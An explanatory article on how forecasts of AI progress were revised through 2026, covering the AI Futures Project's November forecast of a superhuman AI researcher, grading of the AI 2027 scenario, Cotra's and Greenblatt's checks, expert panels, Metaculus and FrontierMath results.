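They had also settled whether their forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI development. Earlier documents implied that they did, although some of the forecasters had been assuming the opposite. From August, according to the AI Futures Project, all the dates assumed that developers go as fast as technically feasible. This kind of clarification can move a median earlier without any news about AI.

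Two corrections instead slowed projected progress. The old code had treated the current rate of progress as the rate without AI's help, which made its projections too fast. In the new version, companies also had to train a model before they could benefit from better algorithms, which slowed projected progress after the automated coder.

### The forecast of November 2026

On November 10, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a harder milestone than the automated coder, would arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most optimistic, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

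Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which roughly matches adding 80% of the 0.9 increase to 1. They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
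| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

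The first three methods leave out further acceleration as agents take over more research, which could make their dates too late. The staff reports may be exaggerated, which would make the date based on them too early. Davidson's model applies only if AI can keep improving itself through better software alone.

The last method reuses the August simulation but keeps only the futures that had reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% had. In the futures it kept, agents usually had much better research taste by September 2026 than the straight-line method assumed, and research kept speeding up. Half of these futures reached SAR by February 2027.

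The forecasters then added a second condition, that AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. This moved the date later, because a higher figure in May leaves less growth between May and November. When the speed-up goes from 1.2 to 1.7, its excess over 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. If the speed-up in May had been only 1.05, the excess would have doubled every 1.6 months to reach the same level, and a forecaster would expect a much steeper rise afterwards.

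The authors published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They had several hypotheses about why their August model had been so wrong, but reached no strong conclusions. The estimate they relied on is also hard to check. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the public version of METR's assessment omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute.

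These uncertainties greatly affect the estimated speed-up from AI. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that, the speed-up from AI would be 1.24, about what the forecasters assumed for May, and most of the case for the November revision would disappear. If instead the overall estimate is right but AI caused only 44% of the acceleration, as in the calculation based on Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute, the speed-up would be 1.4.

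Much of the November change also reflects better measurement. If the research speed-up from agents grew steadily from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, it was already about 1.4 in mid-August, when the forecasters published their previous dates. They could not see it from outside Anthropic, but by November METR had looked from inside the company.

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, which attributed the acceleration to AI making researchers seven times faster, but later came to doubt that AI could have helped them that much. By Tadepalli's calculation, a company whose researchers had sped up sevenfold would rather dismiss 98% of them, or lose 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up its best models. Tadepalli expects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades. OpenAI staff's answers to a similar question imply that AI speeds up overall progress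 by only 10% to 12%.

Google's recovery is another reason to doubt that agents were already driving progress at the leading company. If they had been, its rivals should have found it harder to catch up. Google's public models trailed badly in the spring but were competitive with OpenAI's and Anthropic's by November, even though Google's reported results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli concedes that Anthropic and OpenAI may still be ahead with models they have not released.

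### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

A detailed scenario lets forecasters check all their predictions, not only the final date. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months, and its 2027 intelligence explosion would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if growth in compute and staff also slows.

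The single figure combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

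The 65% estimate also depended on the averaging method, which first grouped the February predictions into categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, with a median of 84%. Both figures fall within the August update's range of 70% to 90%, so averaging the February data differently would have raised the estimate by a similar amount.

Actual progress was furthest behind the scenario in how much AI was speeding up software research. Second Thoughts, an AI newsletter, noted that the speedup was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and argued that the overall grade depended mainly on measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. A reply published there pointed out that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. By September 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion predicted for the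 largest company.

In November the same forecasters concluded that AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later, so the measure that had been furthest behind in February was now ahead. Agents had improved in between, but the February grade used the forecasters' own estimate of uplift, which they had revised downwards, while the November figure used METR's estimate. A forecaster who had moved their dates later because of the weak uplift score would have had to move them back within nine months.

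### Cotra's revision

Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year proved too low almost immediately. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised the figure a little in case the faster recent trend continued. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take the estimate literally, since the test was nearly saturated, but she found the individual results persuasive. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

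She then guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. METR's November figure was about 40 hours, which would grow to only about 50 by the end of the year at the recent rate. Her revision therefore looks too large, although METR's newer tasks are more open-ended than the ones she had in mind. The February result showed that her median was too low, but it was much weaker evidence of how far to raise the median.

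Cotra also considered whether agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might together complete work of any length. Teams divide big projects into smaller tasks, so few projects are a year long in the way that fixing a bug is an hour long. Some agents might therefore manage a project while others did the pieces. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

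### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and run in millions of copies. This description is much closer to Top-Expert-Dominating AI than to an automated coder.

In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 a 6% chance of coming true in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He wanted a way to check the prediction before 2027, so he worked backwards to what agents would have to do along the way. To do this, he compressed the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length.

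| Date | Step required |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Agents usually complete a day of a company's engineering work, and engineers are 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Agents usually complete two weeks' work, and engineers are almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | Agents usually complete many months' work, and engineers are about 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | Agents do all or nearly all research engineering |
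| February 2027 | Agents do all or nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt proposed halving METR's time horizon to estimate the horizon on a company's own tasks. By this measure, agents began close to the schedule and then fell far behind it. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February becomes six hours, slightly short of the March step. The 40-hour horizon in METR's November update becomes 20 hours, or two and a half working days, whereas the September step required months.

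The engineers' speed is harder to judge. In Anthropic's polls, staff reported working 12 times as fast, which would put the company well ahead of the September step. But METR's pilot would put it well behind, unless the older model in that comparison already gave a large speed-up.

Agents were ahead of the schedule at building huge, easily checked programs from scratch. Under the schedule, they would usually be able to do this by around October or November 2026. By March they had already written a web browser and a compiler, though with flaws. Greenblatt acknowledged in a later post for Redwood Research that he had himself underestimated agents at such work.

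His own extrapolation of the trend was also too slow. He had expected a 50% horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, but METR reported 40 hours in November. He correctly predicted that agents would miss the September step but underestimated how far they would get. Anthropic's prediction is still unresolved, since he proposed to count it as false if agents obviously lack these abilities at the start of July 2027. Even if a SAR arrived in February, the median date in the filtered simulation, that would leave only four or five months for the same skill to reach other sciences.

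### Expert panels and prediction platforms

Most forecasters outside this circle expected slower progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months would have done well as a forecast for the next six to 18 months.

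Forecasters' largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance to such a success by the end of 2027.

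Coding forecasts had a similar problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. According to Todd, the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025 was 53%.

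In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Todd blames his early misses on often choosing a number halfway between that trend and the old one. He also misread benchmark scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%, when it can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

The same forecasters mostly expected little effect on national income or employment by late 2026, and so far they have been right. A panellist can therefore admit to being badly wrong about mathematics without changing a forecast about the economy. Murphy and colleagues found that most of their panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Todd's scores are evidence against the panel only for the parts of those forecasts whose dates have passed.

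The wording of a survey question can shift the median forecast more than any event has. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 69 years later, 2116, for the automation of every occupation, even though the two descriptions sound nearly alike.

On the prediction platform Metaculus, the community's forecast date for the first general AI system moved later while agents improved quickly. In early 2025, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2030, with the middle half of the distribution between October 2026 and April 2038. A copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows September 2032. Over roughly the same period, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about one hour to about 12 hours.

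The crowd had also grown, from about 1,500 forecasters to 1,800, so part of the change may come from new forecasters. During 2025, the AI Futures forecasters had also moved their AGI dates later. The March figure predates METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### FrontierMath and the work it left undone

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, rose faster than almost anyone expected. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and that Epoch AI declared it saturated. Todd had forecast that scores on FrontierMath would not reach 97% until 2030.

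The same model averaged only 65% when Epoch AI tried it on its employees' regular work in October. Unlike a FrontierMath problem, much of that work doesn't come with a precise question or an answer that a program can check. The result suggests that difficult reasoning was not the main thing missing from an AI researcher, since SAR should then have followed closely.

Performance on the benchmark did turn out to be a good guide to performance on a harder task, finding new results. Todd had expected a large gap between that and solving problems with known answers, but agents saturated the benchmark and solved the Navier–Stokes problem in the same month.

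### Results that forecasters already expect

How much a result moves a forecast depends on how surprising and how important it is. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, and then said how particular test results would change their estimates. If agents did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the median estimate rose to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. If agents beat people on RE-Bench, the estimates would have changed little, because many forecasters already expected agents to saturate it by 2027.

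Probability theory limits such changes. If a forecaster gives a test result a probability q, seeing that result can multiply their probability for any other event by at most 1/q. If they are 90% sure that a benchmark will be saturated, the limit is 1.11, so seeing it saturated can raise a 20% chance of SAR by some date to no more than about 22%. Agents had probably saturated RE-Bench by mid-2026, but forecasters who had been nearly certain of this had no reason to change their dates.

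By contrast, Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance to the result that moved the November forecast, a 1.7-fold speed-up. A result that unlikely can change the probabilities in a forecast by a factor of 25 or more. METR's estimate could therefore move the date much further than any widely expected benchmark result, and an error in the estimate could mislead the forecast by just as much.
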